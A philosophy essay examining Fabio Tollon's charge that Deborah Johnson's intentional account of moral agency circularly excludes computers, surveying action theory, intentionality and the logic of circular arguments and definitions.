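# Is the intentional account of moral agency circular when it rules out computers?

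## The charge of circularity and the ideas it uses

The intentional account of moral agency is the view that a being can act morally or immorally only when its own mental states, including an intention to act, cause what it does. Deborah Johnson argued on this basis in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers cannot be moral agents, because they have no mental states. Fabio Tollon named the account and rejected it in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019). He replied that Johnson's argument is circular because it assumes what she needed to show, that only beings with humanlike minds can act morally.

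Johnson calls computers "moral entities" and does not think they are morally neutral. One of her examples is a landmine that kills a child many years after the battle for which soldiers laid it. The explosion should not be thought of like a rockfall, because somebody designed the mine to go off under pressure and somebody else put it in the field. Johnson fears that people who treat machines as independent agents will lose sight of the designers and users behind them. Tollon is concerned about what the literature calls a "responsibility gap". As machines come to work with less supervision, they will plainly play a part in some harms for which it is unclear that any human is responsible. He thinks an account of moral agency that has room for machines would help to deal with these harms.

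### Agents, patients and actions

A moral agent is a being that can act morally or immorally and can be answerable for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or can harm or help in a way that matters morally. Most adults are both, but a toddler is only a moral patient. An adult who slaps a toddler wrongs her, but she does not wrong anyone by slapping an adult. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) attributes this difference to toddlers not yet having concepts such as moral wrongness, although they are already agents of a kind because they do things.

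Writers use "moral agent" in different senses. Semler collects several from the literature, including a being that has moral obligations, is open to praise and blame, is competent in moral matters, or governs itself, and points out that a being can fit some of these senses without fitting others. Tollon's definition is less demanding. He counts anything that can in principle be a source of moral action as a moral agent, and leaves open whether it is also responsible in the traditional sense. The sense used here includes answerability because that is what Johnson has in mind when she denies that computers are moral agents. Showing only that a computer can be the source of a harm would therefore not contradict her.

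Both definitions use the word "act", which people also use when they say that acid acts on metal. In the sense that matters here, an action is behaviour that the agent's reasons can explain. If someone asks why Anna is eating a second slice of cake, a good answer might be that she is hungry, or that she does not want to offend her host. If someone asks why she is digesting it, the only answers are about enzymes and muscle. Johnson makes the same distinction, saying that all behaviour has causes but only some of it, unlike a sneeze, can also be explained by what the agent believed and wanted. An eyelid makes much the same movement when it closes on a speck of dust as when someone winks to tip off a friend, but only the wink is an action.

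On some views, action in this sense is not limited to human beings. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts dogs as agents because they perform acts, though he denies that they can deliberate about reasons. A tree that grows leaves performs no act. Semler mentions looser accounts on which anything with goal-directed behaviour is an agent, including bacteria and simple learning programs. On those accounts, computers have long been agents. Johnson could accept this without giving up anything, because being answerable for one's actions requires the more demanding capacity to act for reasons.

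Her argument relies on a necessary condition, which is one that a thing must meet to belong to a certain kind. Being old enough is a necessary condition of having the vote, so a nine-year-old cannot vote. It is not a sufficient condition, because a forty-year-old may lack the vote for some other reason, such as citizenship. Likewise, if mental states are necessary for moral agency, anything without them is not a moral agent, whatever its other qualities. A machine with mental states might still not be one, since the toddler has beliefs and desires and is not a moral agent.

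### Intentionality, intending, mental states and consciousness

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the two meanings of "intentional". In everyday English it means "on purpose". In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. A belief can be about the weather, and a fear can be directed at the neighbour's dog, but neither is something a person does on purpose. Written sentences and maps also have this property, but only because people gave it to them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality.

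Johnson grants intentionality to computers. A search engine takes in words and gives back pages because its designers set it up to do so, and in that sense it is directed at states of affairs in the world. Tollon reads this as derived intentionality, which fits Johnson's account of its origin in designers and users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarizes Johnson as holding both that computers are not intentional and that they have intentionality. These claims are compatible because they use two senses of the word. On her view, computers are directed at things but never do anything on purpose.

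An intending to act is the mental state of settling on doing something. It differs from wanting, since a person can want a cigarette all afternoon and never decide to smoke one. Johnson illustrates it with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both believe that she is about to do something terrible, want her to stop, and could reach a gun. Only John shoots. Johnson argues that he has an intending to act that Jack lacks, and she traces it to John's freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most philosophers of action now think that an intention is something over and above beliefs and desires, with its own role in planning and guiding action. One can accept that intentions exist and are not just strong desires without accepting Johnson's further view that they come from something non-deterministic in human beings.

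Mental states in general are a much wider class, which includes beliefs, desires, intendings, headaches and bad moods. This class only partly overlaps with the class of things that have intentionality. A road sign is about the road ahead but is not a mental state, and a headache is a mental state but does not seem to be about anything, though some philosophers would dispute this. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a state mental. On one family of views, a state is a belief if it represents the world as being a certain way. Functionalists about the mind look instead to the state's role, meaning its causes and effects, and others look to whether crediting the being with beliefs makes sense of its behaviour as a whole. The meaning of "computers have no mental states" therefore depends on which view the speaker holds.

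A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Many mental states seem to have no such feel. Semler imagines a woman named Kaitlyn who believes that Switzerland is a country. She acts on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, yet it would be strange to ask her what the belief feels like. Semler argues that the same is true of intentions. A person who raises an arm may feel its weight, but the intention to raise it has no feel of its own. Some philosophers would object that a being that felt nothing could not really believe or intend anything. But that is a substantive claim about how belief and consciousness are connected, and it needs an argument.

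Semler also distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information to memory, reasoning and other parts of the mind. The standard illustration is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary duplicate of a human being that works exactly as the human does but has no inner experience. It would pull its hand off a hot stove and cry out without feeling pain. A zombie would have access consciousness but no phenomenal consciousness. Semler takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency and denies that phenomenal consciousness is necessary.

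These four ideas are easy to confuse. In the abstract of his thesis, Tollon describes the case against machines as one about missing phenomenal states, but in the next sentence he attacks the requirement of internal states. Semler lists Johnson among the writers who presuppose a need for consciousness without stating it. Semler may be right about what her view assumes, but her conditions for action mention beliefs, desires and an intending to act, but not feeling. Tollon also treats "intendings to act" as Johnson's name for the reasons that beliefs and desires together form, whereas the story of John and Jack works only if the intending is a separate state. These confusions matter because evidence about one of the ideas need not be evidence about the others. For example, a proof that no computer feels anything would not settle whether some computer has beliefs.

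### How a reason can be a cause

Johnson's idea that mental states must cause an action comes from the standard, or causal, theory of action, whose main source is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". When Davidson wrote, many philosophers were sure that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the question, gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

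A woman comes home after dark and flips the light switch. She wants the hall to be lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Davidson calls such a desire and belief together a "primary reason". Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that, on this theory, a primary reason always consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, and a belief that fits it, and that it is a cause of the action. The woman's desire and belief therefore cause her hand to move and also explain why moving it seemed worthwhile to her.

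Davidson insists that reasons cause actions because people often have more reasons than they act on. Suppose that the woman also wants to annoy a neighbour who complains about the light, and knows that flipping the switch will do it. Both desires make sense of what she did. If she flipped the switch only to see where she was going, something must distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she ignored. Davidson's answer is that only the reason she acted on caused the action.

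The belief and desire must cause the movement in the right way. If her wish for light makes her so nervous that her hand jerks and hits the switch, her belief and desire have caused the movement and the light is on, but she did not turn it on intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such cases as the most serious problem for the theory. A minority of philosophers reject the causal part altogether and hold that a reason explains an action by revealing its goal, without causing it.

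On Davidson's theory, people's actions include things they did not intend to do. If a woman turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar in the house, Davidson counts this as one event with two descriptions. It is intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar", but she did both. An account of moral agency built on this theory can therefore cover carelessness and accidents, provided the agent was doing something on purpose at the time.

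The theory alone does not settle which beings have the states it requires. Davidson thought that only humans have them, because he believed that such attitudes depend on language, while other philosophers ascribe beliefs and desires to animals whenever that best explains what the animals do. The theory is also about action in general. When Johnson applies it to moral action, she adds her own claim about freedom and the claim that computers do not meet the requirements.

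The main rival to the intentional account is a functional account, which defines moral agency by what a system does at a chosen level of description and does not require the system to have mental states. Tollon defends a functional account adapted from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders.

### What depends on the answer

Johnson thinks an opponent can either reject her account of moral agency and replace it, or accept it and show that computers meet its conditions. Tollon's charge of circularity is a third kind of reply. It challenges how her conclusion rests on her premises, so it needs no rival account and no evidence about any machine to succeed.

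If the charge is sound, Johnson's argument establishes nothing about machines. Her conclusion might still be true, but it would need other support. If the charge fails, the argument stands until someone shows that one of its premises is false or unsupported. One candidate is the mental-state condition, which says that behaviour can be moral action only if the agent's own mental states cause it. A critic of this premise has to argue about what action and responsibility are, which requires no knowledge of computers. The other candidate is the factual premise that computers do not and cannot have the mental states in question. To challenge it, a critic has to say what it would take for a computer to have a belief or an intention, and then whether any computer could meet that standard.

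## Setting out Johnson's argument premise by premise

Johnson says that she wants to use a conception of moral agency already present in moral philosophy, and she does not set out to defend it. She takes its details from an unpublished manuscript that she wrote with the philosopher Thomas Powers. On this conception, human beings differ from other living things because they can reason about what to do and then choose. She names Kant as its best-known source, but she thinks that utilitarians share it, since urging people to follow a utilitarian principle would be pointless if they could not choose how to behave.

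### Five conditions for action

Johnson lists five conditions that behaviour must meet before it is open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states. These are mental states, and one of them must be an intending to act.
2. There is an outward event, in which the agent moves or does something with its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
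4. The outward event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient.

Suppose a cook knows that a guest is allergic to peanuts. He believes they will make her ill, wants that to happen, and intends to put them in her soup. These mental states cause his hand to move, the peanuts go into the soup, and she becomes ill. He meets all five conditions. If he had instead sneezed and knocked the jar into the soup, she would have become just as ill, but his movement would not have been an action because no intention caused it.

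Johnson attributes the whole list to contemporary action theory, although the condition about a patient comes from ethics. Someone who switches on a light in an empty house performs an action that affects nobody. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, acknowledges that Davidson did not state further conditions for moral agency, and himself adds the condition that the action affect a patient. The list also does not obviously cover omissions, since a man who watches a child drown need not move. Neither problem matters much to the argument about computers, which depends on condition 1.

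Johnson thinks that computers easily meet the other four conditions. A computer produces outward events when it changes the pixels on a screen, makes sounds or alters the states of other machines. Changes inside the computer cause these events and, she says, are "rationally directed" at producing them. The effects may be morally neutral, as when a system warms a room slightly, but a computer can also show someone an offensive image or send a signal that turns off a life support machine.

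Johnson acknowledges that it is unclear what makes some of a computer's states internal, since all of them are physical. She replies that the same puzzle arises for people, whose brain states are as physical as their arms and legs. She also remarks that the language of inner and outer, which comes from the tradition of separating mind from body, may beg the question of whether a non-human thing can be a moral agent. But she sees no special problem for computers, because people distinguish internal from external in roughly the same way in both cases.

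After these concessions, Johnson cannot object that computers have no bodies or that they only manipulate symbols. Her case depends on whether any of their internal states are mental states, and in particular intendings to act.

### The premises and where they come from

The argument needs six premises. Johnson does not number them herself.

1. Behaviour is open to moral evaluation as action only if the agent's own mental states cause it. *Borrowed from tradition.*
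2. One of these mental states must be an intending to act. *Borrowed from tradition.*
3. An intending to act comes from the agent's freedom, which is non-deterministic. *Argued, from the case of John and Jack.*
4. Computers do not have mental states. *Assumed, apart from a short objection to stretching the word "mental".*
5. Even if some states of computers were mental, computers would not have the kind of freedom from which intendings to act come. *Argued.*
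6. No future computer will be different in these respects. *Assumed.*

Johnson concludes that computers "are not and can never be (autonomous, independent) moral agents". The premises about computers together make up the factual premise.

These premises support two arguments that present computers are not moral agents. The shorter one combines the mental-state condition with the claim that computers have no mental states. As a fallback, Johnson argues that even if some of a computer's states did count as mental, none would be an intending that came from freedom. An opponent therefore could not refute her just by proving that a computer had beliefs.

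On the mental-state condition, Johnson reports that "the presumption has always been" that the internal states behind an action are mental. She connects this with the difference between explaining behaviour by causes and by reasons, and points out that it makes no sense to hold someone responsible for a reflex. Powers traces the condition to Davidson and links the intending to Michael Bratman's later work on planning. Davidson's 1963 account of a primary reason did not include an intending, so that requirement was added to the theory later.

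Johnson can reasonably borrow the premise, since she could hardly defend a whole theory of action in a short paper on computers. But its strength then depends entirely on other philosophers' reasons for it, which Johnson mostly leaves out.

Johnson argues that an intending comes from freedom, using the case of John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires although only one of them forms the intending to shoot. The example is good evidence that beliefs and desires alone do not determine what a person will do, but much weaker evidence that the missing factor is non-deterministic. Jack's nervous system might make him slower to decide on anything violent, for instance, and ordinary physical causes could fully determine that difference. Johnson admits that non-deterministic freedom is "somewhat mysterious" but holds that morality and accountability make sense only because human beings have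 it.

Johnson cannot simply borrow this claim from tradition, because the tradition is divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on which capacities make human beings free to act, and continuing debate over whether people have free will at all. Johnson traces the contrast between free humans and everything else to Descartes, who thought that animals and machines behave from necessity, according to laws of nature. She does not defend his doctrine, and she criticises it for leading philosophers to class machines with rocks and ignore both.

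Johnson gives the least support to her claim that computers have no mental states. She allows that people can talk "as if" a computer's internal states were like a person's, but she regards this as metaphor, or as an attempt to change what "mental" means. She thinks that extending the word to computers blurs the idea of moral agency. She does not say what the word's ordinary sense is or which feature of a computer's states puts them outside it. A functionalist about the mind would deny that applying the word to computers extends its meaning. In a footnote she mentions that J. H. Fetzer and B. C. Stahl had explored whether computer states could qualify as mental, but she does not discuss their arguments.

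Cognitive scientists use computation to model thought, but Johnson thinks it is a mistake to move from "this represents moral thought" to "this is moral thought". A program that models a hurricane, for example, does not damage any buildings. Her warning is fair, but it only applies to people who argue from the model alone. Someone could have other grounds for thinking that a computer has beliefs, and Johnson herself says that computers do more than represent, because they act on the world with powerful effects.

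### From "no way of knowing" to "can never"

Johnson anticipates that opponents will use her appeal to indeterminism against her. Neural networks and other systems that learn can come to behave in ways that their programmers do not understand. If such systems are non-deterministic, an opponent might say, they have something like what Kant called a noumenal realm, meaning a side of a being that lies beyond anything people can observe. (Learning does not establish this by itself, since a program can surprise its author while following fixed rules.)

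Johnson does not deny that some computers may be non-deterministic. She first answers that they are not free in the way that humans are. She then suggests it may be more accurate to say that "we have no way of knowing" whether the two kinds of indeterminism are alike. Computers and humans have different kinds of bodies, and the feature that matters morally is mysterious even in humans.

Johnson's remark cannot support the conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents. If nobody can tell whether a machine has the relevant kind of freedom, nobody can rule out that it does. At most, the remark shows that nobody can justifiably call a computer a moral agent, and even that would hold for future computers only if the ignorance were permanent.

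Johnson could close the gap in her argument by assuming that things lack freedom until someone proves otherwise. But she would then have to explain why the same assumption doesn't apply to human beings, whose freedom she also finds mysterious.

Johnson may also base the word "never" on her insistence that future computers, however independently they behave, will be the direct or indirect products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. This claim at least covers every computer that anyone will ever build. But to reach her conclusion, she would also need the premise that nothing people make can have freedom of its own, which she neither states nor defends.

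Johnson's conclusion can also be read more weakly. She begins the paper by saying that computer systems are "not, alone, moral agents", and in her conclusion she puts "autonomous, independent" in brackets before "moral agents". She thinks that even picking out a computer as a separate object abstracts it from the people who build, distribute and use it, and that descriptions that leave these people out are irrelevant to the debate about moral agency. If "independent" means "apart from any human practice", no computer will ever be an independent moral agent, and she does not need a theory of mental states to show it. But on this reading the conclusion rules out very little. A surgeon also depends on instruments other people made and a hospital other people run, and she is still a moral agent.

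### Landmines, worms and moral entities

Much of the paper explains why computers matter morally even if they are not agents. Johnson models the intentionality of artifacts on a mathematical function, which turns certain inputs into certain outputs. A stick also behaves in a regular way when someone swings it at a rock, but it has only a kind of functionality, without intentionality, because nobody designed it to behave that way. Johnson therefore counts computers as "moral entities", which belong to the moral world because of both what people designed them to do and their effects.

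Johnson argues that whenever a computer system behaves, its behavior involves a "triad of intentionality", which consists of the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user. The user has mental states, intends to act, and starts the device. The device has no mental states, but its designer has set it up to respond in a certain way. Johnson compares it to a prosthetic because the user could not act in the same way without it.

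In Johnson's landmine example, the parts of the triad remain connected over many years. The mine's intentionality is narrow and indiscriminate, because enough pressure from any source will set it off. Neither its designers nor the soldiers intended to kill the child it kills, but Johnson still traces the explosion to what they did intend.

Johnson then asks whether a more sophisticated artifact would be different. She imagines a program that searches the Internet for vulnerable computers, injects a worm into them and reports back to its user. It also learns which technique works best on each kind of machine, so eventually neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it works. She thinks this changes nothing important. The program learns as its designer programmed it to learn, and it acts together with the designer and the user. Because they don't know precisely how it works, they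 are taking risks with consequences they cannot foresee, and she says they should be careful about what they release into the world.

This is a sensible claim about the people, but it leaves a difficulty about the program. Johnson says that the program behaves "of necessity" once someone has launched it, and she says the same of computers in general at the end of the paper. A thing that behaves of necessity lacks the freedom she requires, but she can't rely on this because she has already allowed that some computers may be non-deterministic. The two statements are consistent only if "of necessity" here means something weaker, such as "without further human help".

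One can also accept the triad and reject Johnson's conclusion about agency. A soldier who carries out an order contributes to what his officer does, and he is a moral agent himself. Similarly, a computer's contribution to what its designer and user do does not rule out its being a moral agent. Johnson also warns that treating computers as independent agents encourages people to see technology as developing by its own logic, outside human control, and discourages them from intervening. That may be a good reason to avoid calling computers moral agents, but it is not evidence that they are not.

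### Computers as surrogate agents

In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) compare computers with people who act on behalf of others. They say that debates about machine agency usually assume that an agent pursues her own desires and interests and that morality limits how she may do so. A stockbroker or lawyer instead pursues a client's interests within the constraints of her role, and her personal interest is in fulfilling that role.

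Tax-preparation software, which Powers later gave as an example, illustrates the comparison clearly. A person gives the program information, as she would give it to an accountant, and expects the program to work for her within certain limits. A client can sue a human agent who falls below a certain standard of diligence, so Johnson and Powers suggest that people should develop standards for computer agents too, perhaps before putting the agents into operation. They also note that a human agent is often responsible for finding and updating the information she needs, whereas the adequacy of a computer's information seems to depend on the program and the person it serves.

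Powers later wrote that he and Johnson had not contended that computers are genuine moral agents, but this chapter can look like a reversal of Johnson's position. According to its published summary, it will "reveal the moral agency of computers". Van den Hoven and Weckert, who edited the volume it appeared in, *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* (2008), describe it as arguing that computer systems can be considered moral agents, while leaving open the question of their moral responsibility.

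The likely explanation is that "moral agent" has a weaker sense, which Johnson had already mentioned in 2006. In that sense, a person or machine is an agent if it performs a task for someone and its behaviour has moral consequences. In the stronger sense, an agent is comparable to a human moral agent. A lawyer is an agent in both senses, while the tax software is one only in the weaker sense. The conclusion of the 2006 argument must use the stronger sense, because in the weaker sense her own example of a landmine would come close to being a counterexample.

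Johnson later made a similar distinction using the word "autonomy". According to Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Johnson and Merel Noorman argued in 2014 that machines can be autonomous in the engineering sense of operating without human control, but not in the moral sense of choosing freely how to act. Tollon takes their view to be that rules about how a being ought to behave make no sense if it cannot choose freely. This version of the argument relies mostly on freedom.

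### The two replies open to an opponent

An opponent of Johnson's argument has to either say what is wrong with her account of moral agency and supply an alternative, such as Floridi and Sanders's functional account, or accept her account and show that a computer has the mental states it requires.

Powers tries to do this for future computers, despite his earlier work with Johnson. He assumes that human beings are entirely physical, so they have no soul that a computer must lack. He then distinguishes external intentional states, such as those expressed in sentences and maps, from internal ones that belong to the agent and can be its own reasons for acting. In his example, a computer represents where Jones is and that Jones is to be killed, and then uses lethal force against him. Powers thinks that people would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states caused Jones's death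 through the normal running of the software, but not if an electrical surge had switched the gates.

Johnson might answer that nobody can know whether such states mean anything to the computer. Powers replies that he can think of no evidence that they do not. Our evidence about what motivated another person is always outward, such as what they say or write, so he thinks it unfair to demand a look inside the computer.

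He replies mainly to the claim that computers have no mental states. He defines a moral agent as something that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient, and this definition does not mention non-deterministic freedom. Johnson could therefore accept that his computer has beliefs and plans and still deny that it has an intending to act in her sense. To answer her fully, he would have to show that the computer is free in the way she thinks humans are, or argue that an intending does not need that kind of freedom, which would mean attacking her account after all.

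## How to tell whether an argument or a definition is circular

A critic who calls an argument circular may mean that its conclusion is also one of its premises, or that one of its premises has no support apart from the conclusion. If the charge is against a definition, the critic may mean that it explains two terms only through each other, or that it gives a word a meaning that settles the disputed case. Tollon's charge against Johnson could be any of these four, and each needs different evidence and a different reply.

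### When the conclusion is also a premise

The simplest kind of circular argument gives its conclusion, in different words, as the reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* takes an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately. Someone argues that unlimited freedom of speech is good for the state because the community benefits when everyone can express their opinions freely.

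A reader can test for this fault by restating the premise and the conclusion in the plainest words and checking whether they still differ. The repetition can be hard to notice when the two sentences use synonyms or are pages apart. Fixing the argument requires a different premise. A defender of free speech, for example, could look for evidence that governments correct their mistakes sooner when citizens are allowed to criticise them.

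A circular argument can have a true conclusion, and there may be good evidence for that conclusion elsewhere. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) discusses a case from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which a lawyer presents strong evidence that his client is innocent and then closes with the words "My client is innocent, because she is." The closing argument is worthless, but it doesn't weaken the evidence.

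### Why a valid argument need not be circular

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In a sense, then, the premises of every valid argument already contain its conclusion, so one might suspect that all valid arguments are circular.

John Stuart Mill took this suspicion seriously in *A System of Logic*. He granted that an argument such as "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is mortal" begs the question (*petitio principii* in Latin) if its purpose is to prove the conclusion, because nobody can be certain that all men are mortal while still doubting whether Socrates is. *Do Syllogisms Commit the Petitio Principii?* (2014) finds the same complaint in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

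Mill thought the real evidence for Socrates' mortality is the deaths of other people. The general statement "All men are mortal" records that evidence and permits people to apply it to new cases. On a common reading of Mill, the statement is therefore a rule for drawing inferences, not a premise. Skorupski (2005), in *Language and logic*, finds two ideas in Mill's discussion, neither clearly worked out. One is that a general statement is a long list of particular ones, so anyone who infers a single case from it only repeats part of the list. The other is that a general statement expresses a commitment to making certain inferences and does not state a fact.

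A simpler answer to the puzzle does not require a theory of general statements. The philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel hold that an argument should take people from things they already know, or have reason to believe, to things they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts one of Biro's examples. All members of a committee are old Etonians (former pupils of Eton College), and Fortesque is a member, so he is an old Etonian. This has the same valid form as the argument about Socrates. If the only way to establish the first premise is to ask every member where he went to school, someone has to ask Fortesque too, and they can learn nothing about him from the argument. But if a bylaw admits only old Etonians, a person who has read it can learn from the argument where Fortesque went to school without having met him.

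The two situations differ in how anyone could come to know the first premise. The sentences and the logical form are the same in both, so the fault cannot be that the argument is invalid.

### When a premise has no other support

An argument begs the question when it rests on a premise that nobody would have reason to accept unless they already accepted the conclusion. In the extreme case the premise repeats the conclusion, but usually the two make different claims. Descartes gave the example of people who believe the Bible because it is the word of God, and believe in God because the Bible says he exists.

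The test is to list the reasons for the premise, cross out any that depend on the conclusion, and see what remains. This may require tracing the reasons back several steps. Mckeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, therefore counts both direct and indirect premises when he checks whether the conclusion is among the things a reasoner would have to accept.

In a familiar example that Ritola repeats, a bank manager asks a loan applicant for a reference, and he names a Mrs Smith. The manager doesn't know Mrs Smith and asks how she can tell whether Mrs Smith can be trusted. "Oh, I assure you she can," says the applicant. If the manager accepts this, she trusts the applicant because of Mrs Smith, and Mrs Smith because of the applicant. To repair the reasoning, she has to find out from somebody else whether one of them is trustworthy.

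A premise for which the author gives no reason does not necessarily beg the question. The author may have left out good reasons, like someone who states the premise about the committee without mentioning the bylaw. The argument is then incomplete, and other people can complete it. To show that it begs the question, a critic has to show that any support for the premise would have to depend on the conclusion.

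### Whether the fault depends on the audience

Philosophers disagree about whether an argument can beg the question when addressed to one person but not another. Whately thought it could. In a passage that Mill quotes, he says an argument begs the question if the people addressed are unlikely to know or admit one of its premises "except as an inference from the conclusion". His example is someone who argues that a history is authentic because it records certain events, when the only evidence for those events is the history itself. David Sanford's *Begging the Question* also says that the charge generally refers to the beliefs of the person, or sort of person, the arguer is addressing.

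Biro and Siegel defend what Ritola calls an objective account, on which an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises independently of its conclusion, whatever any particular person believes. Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, also leaves out actual audiences. He asks whether a valid argument could help an idealised knower learn something.

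Sanford and Sinnott-Armstrong defend a subjective account, in which circularity depends on how the arguer came by her beliefs. An example supports their view. Someone argues that Jones has never married, so he is a bachelor. If she learned from the municipal registers that he had never married, the argument is good. But if she first decided he was a bachelor because he looked like one, inferred that he had never married, and then forgot where she got the idea, her reasoning is circular when she offers the same argument. Biro and Siegel conceded in 2006 that their own account does not cover such cases, but they said it was meant for judging arguments, not the people who use them.

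Ritola has another example that is hard for the objective account. A man is convinced that a government always follows a certain policy. When a leaked document suggests otherwise, he concludes that the leak must be false. He then treats the falsity of that leak as evidence that later leaks are false too, and his confidence in the government grows. The fault is in how he handles evidence, since he uses his belief to dismiss everything that might count against it.

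The subjective account has trouble with arguments that nobody believes. Ritola imagines a world that contains either a God who makes perception reliable or a demon who makes it unreliable. Two philosophers consider the argument that there is a God because they clearly perceive that there is one. Neither believes in God yet, so neither can have based the premise on a belief in the conclusion. They can still see that the premise is useless until they know which world they live in. Ritola concludes that we need both accounts.

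Other writers connect the fault with the purpose of arguing. Davies (2008), in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*, takes up Frank Jackson's distinction between arguing to work out what follows from certain claims and arguing to convince somebody. Jackson thought that an argument begs the question when people who doubt its conclusion have other beliefs that would lead them to give no weight to the evidence for its premises. Such an argument could still be useful for working out consequences. Douglas Walton treats fallacies in general as deceptively bad arguments that hinder a dialogue, and he thinks different kinds of dialogue have different goals.

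Hazlett (2006), in *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*, argues that people can sometimes reason acceptably in private even though they would beg the question if they presented the same reasoning to others. A likely example is G. E. Moore's proof of the external world, in which he held up his hands and inferred that things exist outside the mind. Perhaps someone who sees her own hands can acceptably draw this conclusion for herself, but the argument is no use against a sceptic who suspects that the hands are part of a dream.

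In *Petitio Principii*, Sgaravatti makes circularity relative to a body of evidence. On his view, an argument is circular if someone with that evidence would need a justified belief in the conclusion before they could justifiably believe the premises. So it matters whether a person has seen the committee's bylaw, but not whether they simply refuse to believe in it. If circularity depended only on what the audience is willing to accept, a stubborn opponent could make any argument beg the question by rejecting a premise.

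This version is the most useful for judging a published argument. Readers can examine the reasons an author gives and the other available evidence, then ask whether an informed person who was undecided about the conclusion would have reason to accept the premises. They don't need to know how she came to her beliefs, which they usually can't find out.

### Terms defined through each other

A definition is circular when it explains a term by using that same term, either directly or through other terms. For example, a dictionary that explains "brave" as "courageous" and "courageous" as "brave" doesn't help anyone who knows neither word. You can test for this by repeatedly replacing each term with its definition until either the original term comes back or only other words are left. The usual repair is to explain one of the terms another way, such as by pointing to a woman who runs into a burning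 house to rescue a child.

Some circles are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the standard definition of powers in arithmetic, which has two clauses:

- m⁰ = 1
- mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m

The second clause explains powers by means of powers, but each use of it lowers the exponent, until the exponent reaches zero and the first clause gives the value. For example, 2³ becomes 2² × 2, then 2¹ × 2 × 2, then 2⁰ × 2 × 2 × 2, which is 8. Mathematicians can also prove that this definition is equivalent to one without the apparent circle.

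Other definitions really are circular but still settle some cases. The encyclopedia gives the example of a predicate, G, which applies to something if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. Socrates is clearly G, and nobody outside these three is. Plato could be either, because the definition is consistent with both answers. Aristotle's case is paradoxical, since he is G if and only if he is not G. So a critic who finds a circle still has to check whether it affects the case in dispute.

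*When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, a forum post, gives a practical example of circular definitions from statistics. To sort points on a graph into clusters, a program assigns each point to the cluster it fits best, but it defines each cluster by averaging the features of the points in it. The program starts with a guess, then alternately updates the clusters and their members until they stop changing. This works well in practice, although the definitions do not always determine a single answer.

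Humberstone (1997), in *Two Types of Circularity*, explains why some circular definitions matter more than others. A definition is analytically circular if the term appears in its own explanation. It is inferentially circular if we must know whether the term applies before we can find out whether the definition is satisfied. Humberstone discusses the theory that an old woman is the same person as a certain girl if she remembers the girl's experiences. Critics object that really remembering an experience, unlike seeming to remember it, requires having been the person who had it. If they are right, we must establish that the woman was the girl before we can count her memory as genuine.

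Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, thinks Humberstone's test is too strict. Suppose someone defines red things as those that look red to normal people in normal light. Philosophers often regard such definitions as harmless, but Burgess argues that they fail the test if using them has to establish the truth about a thing's colour. In practice, people only need good grounds for calling something red. A shopper who sees that a tomato looks red in daylight has such grounds without already knowing its colour.

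### Ruling something out by the meaning of a word

Excluding something by a necessary condition is not circular in itself, even when the exclusion is certain. For example, whales are not fish, because fish have gills and whales breathe with lungs. This argument combines a necessary condition for being a fish with a discovery about whales. If whales had turned out to have gills, they would have met the condition. Gills also matter for a reason unrelated to whales, which is that they help an animal live in water without coming up for air.

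"Submarines do not swim" is different, because everyone agrees about how submarines move and the only issue is whether to call it swimming. English speakers generally do not, but the Russian verb *plavat'* covers both swimmers and ships. If someone defines swimming as moving through water by means of a living body, no improvement in engineering will produce a submarine that swims. This is exclusion by definition: the meaning of a word rules a thing out, so no discovery about the thing could change the verdict.

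Authors are free to give words new meanings, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they cannot establish new facts by doing so. Nobody can make Mercury larger than Venus by redefining "larger". A definition offered as a description of a word's existing meaning must also fit how people use the word. Rudolf Carnap described a middle course, called explication, which keeps a word's central uses and makes the rest more precise for some purpose. An author who openly proposes such a definition may use it to exclude a disputed case, but is wrong to present the exclusion as a discovery about the thing itself.

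Suppose two people agree that murder is wrong, and one argues that executions are wrong because they are murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a form of begging the question, because the other person disputes that executions are murder. A better argument would drop the word "murder" and name the feature that makes executions wrong, such as the deliberate killing of a prisoner who no longer threatens anyone. The other person could then dispute whether that feature matters.

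One can test whether a definition alone excludes something by asking what discovery about that thing would change the verdict. If the answer is clear but nobody has a way to make the discovery, the definition has not settled the matter, and the exclusion still lacks evidence.

### Four questions to ask

An argument can pass some of these tests and fail others, so each question needs its own answer.

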